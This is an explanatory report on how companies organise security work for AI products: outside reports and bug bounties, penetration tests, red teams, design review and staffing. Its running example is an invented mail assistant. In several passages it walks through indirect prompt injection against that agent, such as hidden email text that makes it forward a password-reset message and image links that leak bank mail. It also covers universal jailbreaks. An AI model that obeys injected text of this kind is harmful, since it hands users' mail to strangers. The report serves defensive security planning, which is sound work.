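# Organising security for AI products: outside reports, offensive testing and architecture review

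## What is being defended, and the three ways flaws are found

An AI product is software made up of a machine-learning model and the application, tools, data and infrastructure around it. Like all software, it ships with security flaws, which are mistakes that let someone read, change or break what they should not. The company behind it learns of these flaws in three ways. Outsiders report them, testers whom the company employs or hires attack the product, and reviewers examine the design, usually before launch. Security teams record each suspected or confirmed flaw as a finding, whoever found it, so that someone can assess and fix it.

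Work on outside reports is reactive, because the company acts after somebody else, a friendly researcher or a criminal, has found the flaw. Testing and design review are proactive, because the company looks first. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) draws the line a little differently, between defenders who monitor and contain attacks and testers who simulate them. This report goes by who found the flaw first. Even a company that tests constantly needs reactive work, because it will miss some flaws, and if outsiders have no way to report them, it will learn of some from press reports.

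### The mail assistant

The mail assistant, an invented product used here as an example, reads and sends a user's email. It is an agent, an AI product that uses tools to take actions such as browsing, running code or sending messages.

The assistant is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary application code builds the model's input, called the prompt, from the company's system instructions, the user's request and any material the request needs. The system instructions come first and state whom the assistant works for, when it should ask before acting and what it should refuse. Some of the model's output is an answer for the user, and some is a request to use a tool, which the application carries out.

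The assistant has three tools. It can read every message in the user's mailbox through a credential the user granted, open web links, and send mail in the user's name. It also has a memory, which stores notes that the model writes in one session and receives again in later ones. The servers and databases that host the product store every customer's credentials and notes together.

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The mail assistant has at least six:

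1. Incoming mail enters the prompt. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model.
2. Web pages enter the prompt too, and every request for a page also sends something out, since a web address can carry data inside it.
3. Model output becomes action. The application turns a line of text into a sent message under the user's authority.
4. Memory carries text forward. A note that the model wrote while processing a stranger's email comes back next week looking like the assistant's own knowledge.
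5. The user's request meets the system instructions, which the user has no right to override.
6. Customers share the hosting, and one customer's session must never reach another's mailbox.

### Ordinary flaws, and flaws that come from the model

If the server fetches messages by number without checking who owns them, any customer can change the number and read someone else's mail. This flaw is at the sixth boundary and doesn't involve the model. The exploit works every time, and an engineer can fix the flaw completely by adding the missing check.

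Now suppose a stranger sends the user an email containing white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the latest password-reset message to an outside address. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the model follows the hidden instruction. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called "indirect" here because the text arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or web page, rather than from the user.

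The familiar comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads security engineers, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing user input to the database in a separate slot, so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. This works because a database treats commands and data as different things, which a language model does not. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the company's instructions and a stranger's email. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give instructions priority. Both help, but neither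 creates the separation that parameterised queries rely on.

David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with its own privileges that an outsider can talk into using them on the outsider's behalf. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, only less likely and less harmful. He recommends judging the potential harm by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to any tool the model can call. For the mail assistant, that means reading the whole mailbox and writing to anyone as the user.

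Many of the interesting flaws combine the two kinds. Suppose the assistant displays its summaries as a web page that loads images automatically. A malicious email instructs the model to include an image whose web address contains the text of the user's last bank message. If the model complies, the user's browser requests the image and sends the bank message to the attacker's server, without any use of the send function. The injection works because of the model's nature, but automatic image loading is an ordinary software decision that an engineer can reverse in an afternoon.

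OpenAI appears to have such cases in mind. In its job advertisement *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products*, it seeks someone to find vulnerabilities that emerge from the interactions between applications, infrastructure, tools and models. At Google, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) write in *How Google Does It* that the "vast majority" of AI security issues arise when a model is put into a product and gains the ability to act. They give no count, so this is one company's experience rather than a measurement, but it fits the example above. The same model in a bare chat window, with no mailbox and no images, would have had nothing to leak.

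### What each source of findings is good for

An outside report is a message from someone with no duty to the company who believes they have found a flaw. A vulnerability disclosure programme gives such people a published channel and rules for reporting, and a programme that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. Someone must then triage each report, which means deciding whether it is valid, new and in scope, how severe it is and who must act. Outsiders attack the live product, and there are many of them, who may think in ways the company's staff do not. But they cannot reach internal systems or unreleased features, and people who would rather sell or use a flaw do not report it, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that a product is secure.

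In a penetration test, authorised testers spend a limited time trying to find as many exploitable flaws as possible in a defined target. A vulnerability assessment, by contrast, lists known weaknesses without exploiting them, often using automated scanners. Harguess and Ward point out that a scan may flag an outdated library but cannot show whether an attacker could exploit it, or what happens when two minor weaknesses are combined. Penetration testers find out by trying to break in. They usually work on a staging copy rather than the live service, which protects customers but means they can miss flaws caused by differences between the two.

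A red team engagement is an authorised exercise that imitates a particular attacker pursuing a goal, and it tests detection and response as well as the product. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a *red team exercise* as assessing the security capabilities of both the organisation and its systems. Secrecy is part of the method. Under the European Union's 2025 rules for testing financial firms, published on EUR-Lex, the firm's defenders learn that a test took place only after the active phase ends. A red team that reaches its goal by one route has no reason to catalogue the others, so red teaming is a poor way to get a long list of flaws.

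Architecture review examines a product's design, usually before launch, for flaws in its trust boundaries and permissions. Reviewers work from a threat model, a written account of what is protected, from whom, how it could be attacked and what stops the attack. For the mail assistant, one entry might be that anyone with an email address could steal the mailbox contents by sending a message with hidden text that makes the assistant send them out in a web request, and that nothing currently prevents this. Reviewers can write that entry before anyone has written code. They cannot find coding mistakes or places where the running system no longer matches its diagram, and they cannot tell how often the model would follow the hidden text.

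Prices are easier to find for testing than for the other two. Sencode's *Pricing Document* (2024), from a British testing firm, lists a single rate of £1,050 a day for penetration tests, red team assessments and cloud configuration reviews, so the cost depends on the number of days. One tester for ten days costs £10,500. The EU rules for financial firms require at least twelve weeks of active red teaming, and an internal team must have a lead and at least two other members. Three people working full time for twelve weeks make 180 person-days, or £189,000 at Sencode's rate, excluding threat intelligence, planning and the report. These rules don't apply to the maker of a mail assistant, which could commission a smaller, cheaper test. Assuming a design review takes two reviewers and one product engineer three days, it would use nine person-days, or £9,450 at the same rate.

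| Source of findings | Good at finding | Tends to miss | When it comes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside report | Flaws in the live product, including combinations nobody inside imagined | Internal systems; flaws whose finders stay silent | From first release onward | Any bounties, plus staff time on every report, valid or not |
| Penetration test | Many exploitable flaws in a defined target, with proof | Parts out of scope; usually, whether defenders would notice | Before release, then after changes | £10,500 for one tester, ten days |
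| Red team engagement | Chains of flaws across the system; gaps in detection | Flaws off the path to the goal | Once the product is live and someone monitors it | £189,000 for three people, twelve weeks |
| Architecture review | Missing boundaries and excessive permissions | Coding errors; how often an attack works | At design, and when tools or permissions change | £9,450 for nine person-days |

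The UK government's guidance page *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (updated October 2024) advises teams to build their own testing skill because it is cheaper than hiring a third party and allows more frequent tests. Employing AI specialists may not be cheaper, though. OpenAI offers $347,000 to $490,000 a year for the agent-testing post, or roughly $1,600 to $2,200 a day over 220 working days, before equity and overheads. That is more than Sencode charges, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because the post is principal-level. More frequent testing is still the better argument for employing such specialists.

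### Why periodic tests fit AI products badly

The older approach is to test on a schedule. UKHSA's *Penetration testing*, a standard from the UK's public health agency, calls for a test before the first release to production, at least once a year, and after any significant architectural change. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, on a site for software testers, compares the exercise to a financial audit, an outside check on whether the daily bookkeeping works. This approach is sensible for a payroll system. The audit idea still applies to AI products, but a yearly interval doesn't suit them, for several reasons.

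One is chance, because the same attack on the same model can fail nine times and work the tenth. Fabian and Rosenblatt therefore liken attacking AI to social engineering, or talking people into things. To account for chance, testers record an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a given attack, or attacker, achieves its stated goal. Suppose an injected email works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An attacker who sends it to 1,000 users of the mail assistant should expect about ten successes and is almost certain to get at least one. A test result of "attempted, not reproduced" is therefore reassuring about an ordinary flaw but is very weak evidence that this one is absent.

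The product also changes between tests. OpenAI calls its agents "rapidly evolving" in the advertisement and wants them tested continuously. If the mail assistant's maker replaces the model every two months, a yearly test covers one version in six. The clause about architectural change doesn't solve this, because a new model can change the success rate of every measured attack without changing the architecture diagram.

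Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that small code changes often fix ordinary vulnerabilities, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They show that conventional security has similar problems. There is no general fix for Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, or for the insecure protocol that routes traffic between networks on the internet. The industry responds by blocking known exploits, making new ones harder to develop and adding further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend classifying AI flaws in the same way, with prompt injection as a class and each way of carrying it out in a particular product as a separate vulnerability.

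That makes it unusually important to search for variants, which are other instances of a known flaw's underlying cause, in the same product or another one. If mail can inject instructions into the assistant, calendar invitations and attached documents probably can too. Variants also occur across companies. Sinha and colleagues describe a technique for extracting a model's training data that researchers disclosed to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, and Google later released models that had it too.

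### AI red teaming and conventional red teaming

Organised attack exercises are much older than language models. The Bank of England and other regulators have run secret, intelligence-led attack exercises on British financial firms since 2014, under the scheme set out in the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and by David C's account peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that relied on databases had defended against it. Safer defaults have made it rare, but only after a decade of breaches. The term "prompt injection" appeared only in 2022, by which time "red teaming" had acquired a second meaning among AI researchers.

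A conventional red team picks an attacker to imitate, gives that attacker a goal and attacks the whole organisation. "AI red teaming" often means something looser, in which people or programs feed a model inputs until it misbehaves, with no particular attacker in mind. Sinha and colleagues cite a systematic review that compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on the conventional kind. None of the conventional papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the target or agreeing the terms of the exercise beforehand. Published papers are a skewed sample, since companies keep most of their engagements private. Google's AI red team, as Fabian and Rosenblatt describe it, does start from a defined attacker with capabilities and goals, and it works jointly with the company's traditional red team.

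Sinha and colleagues want the two practices merged. They acknowledge an opposing view, that AI flaws differ in kind and need their own disclosure centres and bounty programmes, and that treating them as cybersecurity flaws during a period of rapid change would impose the wrong structure. They reply that attackers take the easiest path, whichever department owns it. The image leak in the mail assistant seems to support them. Testers who only prompt the model would note that it can produce an odd link, and testers who only probe the web code would note that summaries load remote images, a minor privacy fault, but neither group would have found the theft.

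### Security testing and testing for harmful content

Much of what is called AI red teaming looks for jailbreaks, inputs by which a user gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. If the mail assistant's owner coaxes it into writing a convincing fraud letter, the company has a problem and a third person may be harmed, but nobody has broken into anything, because the user holds the account. A security flaw gives an attacker access or powers that belong to someone else. Jailbreaks and security flaws call for different expertise and different people to judge severity, and companies tend to give them to separate teams. At Google, a Trust and Safety team does the content-abuse testing and shares what it learns with the AI red team. OpenAI places its agent penetration tester in Security, while its *Red Team Specialist* works in Intelligence and Investigations, mainly on what cyber attackers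 could do with the company's models and whether the safeguards hold.

Content testing and security testing overlap, and the literature blurs the line further. Harguess and Ward treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as a single tactic, and their example of an AI penetration test is a set of prompts asking a model about illegal drugs and money laundering, which is a content test by the distinction above. The two are easy to confuse because the wording that gets a model to break its rules works much the same whether the user types it or a stranger hides it in an email, so a jailbreak found by content testers may later be used in an injection attack. OpenAI's advertisement for the red team specialist lists indirect prompt injection and agent hijacking among the duties, along with a share of the work on its Safety Bug Bounty, though a job advertisement shows what a company intends, not what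 it does. For the mail assistant, a practical rule is to ask who is harmed. If a stranger's text can make the user lose their mail, the finding belongs to security, whichever team found it.

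## Dividing the work among teams

A company staffing this work has to decide whether its testers form one central team or sit inside product teams, whether the same people test products and review designs, how much to buy from outside firms, and who can delay a launch. These decisions predate AI products. Hansen (2020), then a security vice-president at Google, writes in *Introducing our new book "Building Secure and Reliable Systems"* that he has seen people at companies of every size struggle over whether security should be centralised or federated, independent or embedded, operational or consultative. Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues write in *Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*, a chapter of that book, that the choice depends heavily on the organisation's objectives and culture.

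Job advertisements are the most detailed public evidence of how AI companies have chosen to divide security work among teams, but they show what companies intend rather than what they do, and companies rewrite them every few months.

### A central team, or testers inside product teams

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018. The team works across the company and tests for both security flaws and harmful content. By October 2024, it had run more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google also has a central AI red team, which writes up its exercises as attack narratives for the teams concerned.

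A central team sees many products, so its members can take a trick that worked on a calendar tool and try it on a mail assistant the following week. It can employ specialists who would not have enough work on a single product, and a product manager with a launch date cannot redirect its staff. Its weakness is that products have to wait their turn. By Microsoft's figures, there were fewer operations than products, so the average product got less than one operation to itself, and the results of an operation go out of date when the model changes.

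Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, takes the other approach. Its advert *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team* (2026), reposted on a job site, says the team exists to close the "Agentic Launch Gap", the period in which new AI capabilities outpace traditional security reviews. The team's engineers embed with product teams, look for architectural flaws during design, before formal reviews begin, and turn their findings into automated tests. The company contrasts them with red teams that "hand off reports and move on". A later version, Google's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026), still describes the launch gap and the design-stage work but drops that contrast and the word "embed". The change may be only editorial, but it is a reason not to infer how the teams are organised from one copy of an advert.

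According to Google DeepMind's *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team* (2026), the DeepMind team concentrates on the model and agent layers and leaves conventional infrastructure to Google's core security staff. This lets a small unit move quickly, but someone has to be responsible for the boundary between the two teams. The mail assistant's image leak occurred at such a boundary. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe one way to cover it, in which Google's traditional red team breaks into an internal system to put the AI red team in position for its own attack.

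Embedding also takes a lot of people. A large product can justify its own security staff, but most products cannot. Chrome was one of the first products at Google to have its own, according to Google's *Organization and Culture*. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, found that product teams always grew faster than its security staff, however many experts it hired, so it trains people in product teams as "Security Guardians". AWS's *SEC11-BP08 Build a program that embeds security ownership in workload teams* advises other companies to let such teams make their own security decisions, which the security team still validates in a review.

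AWS reports that its reviews of new services and features took 26.9% less time when a guardian was involved. The guardian may deserve only part of the credit, because teams with a guardian may also be the ones that prepare best for reviews. A guardian is probably the only form of embedding that a company the size of the mail assistant's maker can afford on every product. The guardian would be an engineer on the product who knows that a fourth tool, or a new kind of content entering the prompt, needs a review.

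### Testing and design review in one team or two

OpenAI combines offensive testing and architecture review in one role for agent products. The engineer runs penetration tests, reviews code and architecture, works with product engineers on fixes and checks that the fixes hold. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Security* (2025) appears to be an earlier version of the same job posting. It emphasised open-scope red team and purple team operations (in a purple team, attackers and defenders work together) and help with improving detection. The newer posting leaves out these operations and adds architecture review and the checking of fixes. Judging by the postings, the job has moved away from imitating attackers and towards removing flaws from particular products.

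Other OpenAI roles overlap with it. *Security Engineer, Application Security* covers code review, penetration testing, threat modelling and vulnerability tracking. *Security Engineer, Agent Security* belongs to a team that designs controls for agents and writes threat models. *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* covers company-wide red team operations, and *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* covers building agents that attack the company's own systems. Overlap has some value because two people with different habits may look at the same boundary. But if three teams can each write a threat model for one agent, the company needs a rule about whose version counts when they disagree.

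Anthropic divides the work differently, putting threat modelling, design reviews, vulnerability management, the bug bounty and the disclosure programme under one manager, the *Application Security Engineering Manager*. A separate *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* leads red and purple team engagements and runs penetration tests on high-value deployments, according to the listing on the Effective Altruism website. The *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) works in the trust and safety department and looks mainly for abuse, such as payment fraud and coordinated manipulation of accounts, but the duties also include finding technical flaws in the products.

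When one team handles both outside reports and design review, its engineers can apply what they learn from reports to new designs. An engineer who assesses a report on Monday that a calendar invitation can inject instructions into the mail assistant may be reviewing the design of a new document reader on Thursday, and will ask about injection there. Separate teams have to share the lesson through a database or a meeting. Combining report triage with penetration testing is harder, because reports arrive at any hour and interrupt other work, while a good penetration test needs several undisturbed weeks. If a company gives one person both jobs without protecting the testing time, that person will tend to finish the triage but not the testing.

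### How independent testers need to be

Suppose an engineer reviews the mail assistant's design and recommends that summaries never load remote images. The product team agrees. Three months later the same engineer tests the product, tries images and finds them blocked. She does not try the link previews that the app now generates, because she believes she already closed that route. She also has a small stake in the design being sound, since she approved it. A tester who had never seen the design would not assume the route was closed and might try the previews in the first hour.

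Now suppose a separate team tests the assistant, finds the flaw in the previews and sends a forty-page report. The report sits in a queue because the product engineers have started on the next release, nobody on the testing team knows which of them owns the preview code, and the suggested fix would break a feature the testers did not know about.

Companies often have to weigh these two failures against each other. Suppose a product launches with 20 exploitable flaws. A separate team finds 14 but gets only half of them fixed, which leaves 13 in the product. An embedded team shares some of the designers' blind spots and finds only 10, but it gets nine fixed, which leaves 11. The separate team would do better only if it got more than about 64% of its findings fixed. A company can read its own fix rate from its tracking system, but the number of flaws each team misses is much harder to learn.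 A company that decides by the figures it has will therefore probably lean towards embedding. Google DeepMind's advert gives no figures to support its point about unread reports.

The best result in this example comes from a different split, in which the separate team looks for flaws and someone inside the product team gets them fixed. If the separate team finds its 14 and nine in ten of those are fixed, only seven or eight flaws remain. So independence matters most for finding flaws, and closeness to the product for getting them fixed.

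The usual remedies try to get some of both, and they address different problems:

- Rotation deals with blind spots. Whoever reviewed a product's design does not lead its next test. The new tester needs time to learn the product, so rotation costs some hours on each engagement.
- A separate reporting line deals with pressure. AWS says that its security teams report directly to the chief executive while working inside the business units, so a product manager cannot quietly ask a tester to lower a severity rating. But a tester who reports to the chief executive can still believe her own design argument.
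- An outside firm can help with both problems, at a price.

### Staff or contractors

Microsoft used both on Recall, a Windows feature that saves searchable snapshots of the user's screen. CRN's *Microsoft AI PC Recall Feature Gets Security Update* reports that the company's Offensive Research and Security Engineering team spent months on design reviews and penetration testing. An outside security vendor, which Microsoft did not name, then did its own design review and penetration test. A single in-house team thus did both jobs, which runs against the argument for independence, but the outside firm repeated both as a check.

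Outside firms bring experience from other clients and had no part in the design, but the client pays for the time they spend learning the product. If a tester at Sencode's £1,050 a day spends three days of a ten-day test learning how the mail assistant works, the seven days of testing cost £1,500 each. In-house testers learn the product once, so each repeat test costs less, and they are still there six months later when an engineer asks what a finding meant.

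An outside firm's independence is also limited, because the client chooses the firm, writes the scope and decides whether to hire it again. The client can get more for its money by having the firm write its own threat model before seeing the client's. If the firm lists a boundary that the client's reviewers left out, the client learns of the gap before anyone has run an attack.

The company behind the mail assistant could sensibly handle outside reports, design reviews and repeated testing itself, and hire a testing firm about once a year and before any launch that gives the assistant a new power over the user's data. Outsourcing all the testing would suit a company with one simple product that rarely changes.

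### Who may delay a launch

A security review does little if the launch goes ahead regardless of what the reviewers find. Of the companies here, AWS gives its reviewers the most authority, as they make a "go or no-go decision" on every release. When a service fails its first review, AWS investigates why, so that the next team catches the problem earlier.

Job adverts from other companies describe influence rather than a veto. The lead of DeepMind's Agentic Red Team manages relationships with product leaders to "influence launch criteria". In *Application Security Engineer*, from earlier in 2026, Anthropic wanted someone who could "drive consensus without direct authority". In the August update of Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025), the engineer is an "embedded security owner" who advises on launches. Someone more senior may hold a veto in all these cases, which adverts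 for engineers would not normally mention.

The argument for giving reviewers a veto is that product managers feel the effects of a delay immediately, while the harm from a flaw comes later and often falls on someone else. But a veto can also lead teams to avoid reviewers by bringing them designs late, describing features as minor changes, or splitting one launch into several small ones. Reviewers also have a reason to say no too often, because they take the blame for a breach but get no credit for a product that ships on time.

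Agreeing the conditions early removes some of this conflict. The mail assistant's team could settle two at the design stage: the application must ask the user before it sends mail to an address the user has never written to, and no attack in the company's collection may succeed in 300 attempts. Either side can check both, so neither needs an argument in launch week. The first matters more because it holds even when the model follows injected instructions. If a problem arises that the conditions don't cover, the reviewer can stop the launch, and one named executive can overrule her in writing and set a date by which the company must fix the flaw. Security teams call such a decision risk acceptance, and Anthropic's application security manager oversees the process for it.

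Outsiders may be able to stop a launch when a company's own staff cannot. Microsoft planned to ship the Recall preview on 18 June 2024. Shortly before that date, it announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that the feature would be off by default and that it would encrypt the search index. It then postponed the roll-out altogether under pressure from the security community, according to the headline of ITPro's *Microsoft delays roll-out of Windows Recall feature after pressure from security community*. In late September, Microsoft explained the feature's security design in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). The company had to make these changes in public, after it had announced a date, though they would have been far easier to make at the design stage.

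### One quarter for a team of eight

All the numbers in this plan are illustrative. The mail assistant's maker has eight security people who handle outside reports, design reviews and testing for all its products. They form one team because two teams of four would struggle whenever somebody went on leave. Within the team, nobody leads a test of a design they reviewed.

Eight people at 40 hours a week have 4,160 hours over 13 weeks. Leave, illness, meetings, hiring and training take 1,160 of those, so 3,000 remain, or 375 per person.

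The team receives 20 outside reports a week, or 260 in the quarter. Four in five are invalid, duplicates or out of scope, and take an hour each. The other 52 take eight hours each, because someone has to reproduce the flaw, find its cause and identify the engineer who owns the code. Triage needs 624 hours in total. Each of the twelve design reviews takes two reviewers three days, or 48 hours, for a total of 576. Each of the three test engagements takes two testers about five weeks, or 300 hours. The team also spends three hours on each of 100 findings, helping engineers with the fix and testing it again. Tooling gets 400 hours, and a reserve of 200 covers incidents and urgent launches.

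Then the reports double to 520, with the same proportion valid. Triage takes another 624 hours, and helping to fix the 52 extra valid findings takes 156, so the team must find 780 more hours, about a quarter of its capacity. The table compares the plan with two ways of finding those hours.

| Work | Plan | Cut what nobody will miss | Delegate and buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of outside reports | 624 | 1,248 | 1,248 |
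| Design reviews | 576 | 576 | 416 |
| Test engagements | 900 | 600 | 340 |
| Help with fixes, retesting | 300 | 456 | 456 |
| Tooling | 400 | 0 | 340 |
| Reserve | 200 | 120 | 200 |
| Total hours | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Tooling would shorten triage, but the tempting middle course cuts it first because no customer will complain, then cuts one engagement and part of the reserve. If a tool took 300 hours to build and halved the time spent on invalid reports, it would save 104 hours a quarter at the old volume and make up the build time in almost three quarters. At the new volume it would save 208 hours a quarter and make up the build time in about a quarter and a half, so the team would be cancelling the tool just as it became worth building. Anthropic's adverts suggest that the company has already invested in such tooling. In the text from early 2026, engineers validate bounty submissions.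 In the August text, Anthropic's own model, Claude, does the first-line triage and engineers take the reports that need judgment. Anthropic does not say how many hours this saves.

In the last column, guardians in the product teams take the four simplest reviews, and the security team spends eight hours checking each one. A firm runs one engagement for about £39,000 (300 hours at Sencode's rate), and the security team spends 40 hours briefing and supervising it. The team runs one engagement itself and postpones the third, preferably the one on the product whose tools and permissions have changed least. It cuts only 60 hours from tooling. This plan costs money and moves work onto product engineers, so the team needs agreement from people outside security before adopting it.

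The calculation also depends on how many of the extra reports are valid. If all 260 were invalid, they would add only 260 hours, a third of the burden, and no fixes. The team should therefore count valid and invalid reports separately before it cancels anything. There is some reason to expect more valid ones. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, says that bug bounty programmes are receiving many more vulnerabilities, which he takes as evidence that AI has put offensive skills within reach of more people. He gives no number, and other companies may see a different mix from the one he sees at Google.

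Triage at the planned volume takes 48 hours a week. Two people can cover it at about 29 usable hours each, so each of the eight team members is on duty one week in four. Anthropic describes a similar shared rotation that also covers incidents and launch advice. At double the volume, triage needs between three and four people, so everyone is on duty nearly every other week, and a five-week engagement with the same two testers becomes very hard to schedule. If reports stay at that level for a second quarter, the team is about two people short.

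## Receiving and judging reports from outside

The quarterly plan for the team of eight allowed one hour for an invalid report and eight hours for a valid one. In that time, someone receives the report, reproduces the flaw, checks whether another researcher reported it earlier, rates its severity, decides the reward and replies. Before the first report arrives, the company has to publish what it wants reported and promise not to sue people who report it.

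Suppose a researcher opens an account with the mail assistant, fills the mailbox with invented messages and sends it an email containing hidden text. When she asks for a summary, the assistant forwards the newest message to another address of hers. She tries this 20 times and it works four times. Under their published rules, the large AI companies would handle her report in quite different ways.

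### Publishing the scope and the legal promise

Breaking into a computer system is a crime in most countries, and a researcher testing a live product can look much like an intruder. Companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the programme's rules. In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic makes this promise to anyone who tests only to report flaws, does no more than prove that a flaw exists, keeps no data and stays out of other people's accounts. Microsoft also attaches a legal safe harbour to its terms, according to its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated in November 2026.

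The promise is limited because Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and no company can waive another company's right to sue. The second limit matters more for agents than for ordinary websites, because agents access other people's systems. In the rules of its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) requires anyone testing the risks of MCP, a protocol that connects agents to outside tools, to obey the terms of service of any third party involved. A researcher testing whether a web page can inject instructions into the mail assistant should put the page on her own server.

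Test accounts remove much of the remaining danger. OpenAI requires researchers to own any account they use as a victim, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Anthropic also requires researchers to register with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that hosts its bounty, and to include their HackerOne username in every request. Its staff can then identify a researcher's traffic in the logs, which helps them tell the researcher from a criminal and find the session she reports.

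A company with two reporting programmes has to decide how to handle reports sent to the wrong one. OpenAI's safety and security teams reroute reports between their programmes. Anthropic ran a separate disclosure programme until May, then closed it and directed all reporters to its bounty programme (Anthropic, 2026). The mail assistant's maker needs only one address for reports. Outsiders cannot know how a company divides its teams, and users remain exposed while a report sits in the wrong inbox.

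### How four companies draw the line for AI flaws

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic generally won't pay in their public programmes for a jailbreak that affects only the person who wrote it. Google gave three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024). A jailbreak typically affects the user's own session, so its harm to others is hard to assess. Staff struggle to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter earns a reward. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be infeasible.

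Prompt injections are also numerous and alike, but the victim is usually someone other than the attacker. That probably explains a rule in Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in October 2025. The programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, yet it pays for attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and such attacks can begin with an injection. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes one of Google's own examples, an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. An injection that steals mail from a flagship product can earn up to $15,000 before bonuses, while one that only changes how the model talks earns nothing.

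Google directs reports about content to the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that the button captures details the safety teams need for diagnosis, such as user context and model version.

OpenAI divides outside reports between two programmes. Its Security Bug Bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities, including any that give users access beyond their permissions. The Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers attacks in which a third party uses text to hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. OpenAI requires these attacks to work at least 50% of the time. The safety programme excludes jailbreaks but considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and there are discrete steps to fix them.

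That last condition suits some injection reports better than others. If David C of the NCSC is right that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, then "the model obeyed a stranger" has no discrete fix, but "the assistant sends mail to a new address without asking" does. Researchers do better to report the unapproved email as the flaw and the injection as its cause.

Microsoft's severity classification, published by late 2024, sorts AI flaws by their consequences. An injection that steals another user's data or acts with that user's privileges is a security vulnerability, while one that only alters the model's output is a content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately. Microsoft typically pays no bounty for injections in its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

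Anthropic limits its public bounty to infrastructure and code, and excludes problems with the model's content and responses. Its policy does not name prompt injection. The researcher with the mail flaw would have to argue that the flaw lies in what the application allowed, not in what the model wrote.

| Company | Injection that harms another user | Jailbreak in one's own session | Where jailbreaks go instead |
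|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Pays for listed consequences, such as stolen data | Out of scope | Feedback button in the product |
| OpenAI | Pays if it works at least half the time | Out of scope | Private campaigns on chosen harms |
| Microsoft | Critical, or Important if the user must act | Typically no bounty | Separate assessment of content issues |
| Anthropic | Not named in the policy; needs a working proof | Out of scope | An email address and a programme by application |

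The private programmes show how to buy jailbreaks sensibly. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants try to make the model answer a fixed set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a comparable jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The fixed questions give judges specific answers to mark, and requiring universality excludes the many narrow tricks. That requirement also leaves most jailbreaks without a buyer among the four. 0DIN, a bounty programme covering many companies' models, buys some of these, paying $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary one.

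### Receiving and reproducing the report

Both Anthropic and OpenAI (2025) aim to acknowledge a report within three business days. An acknowledgement takes little effort and gives the researcher a reason not to publish in frustration, but someone still has to reproduce the flaw to establish whether it is real.

To confirm an ordinary flaw, such as a missing ownership check on messages, a triager follows the reported steps and sees the result. Google found AI flaws much harder to reproduce. Two models in the same family can respond differently to the same query, and one model may give different responses to it even under identical conditions. Fine-tuning also changes over time, so an issue can disappear and come back. Google's staff sometimes failed to reproduce a well-written report that came with a clear video. They couldn't know whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken,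 or the flaw appeared only about once in a hundred attempts.

The mail assistant's maker can avoid much of this trouble if its report form asks for the malicious email as a raw file (a screenshot loses the hidden text), the account, the time of each attempt, and the number of attempts and successes. With the account and time, an engineer can look up which model version ran and what its prompt contained, then replay the attempt with the same version and prompt. A researcher cannot supply the model version if the product doesn't display it.

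### What a 50% threshold leaves out

Requiring a minimum success rate for reported flaws saves triagers time. Checking a flaw that works 1% of the time calls for 300 attempts, which take ten hours by hand at two minutes each. If the flaw works half the time, five attempts will almost always reveal it, and they take ten minutes.

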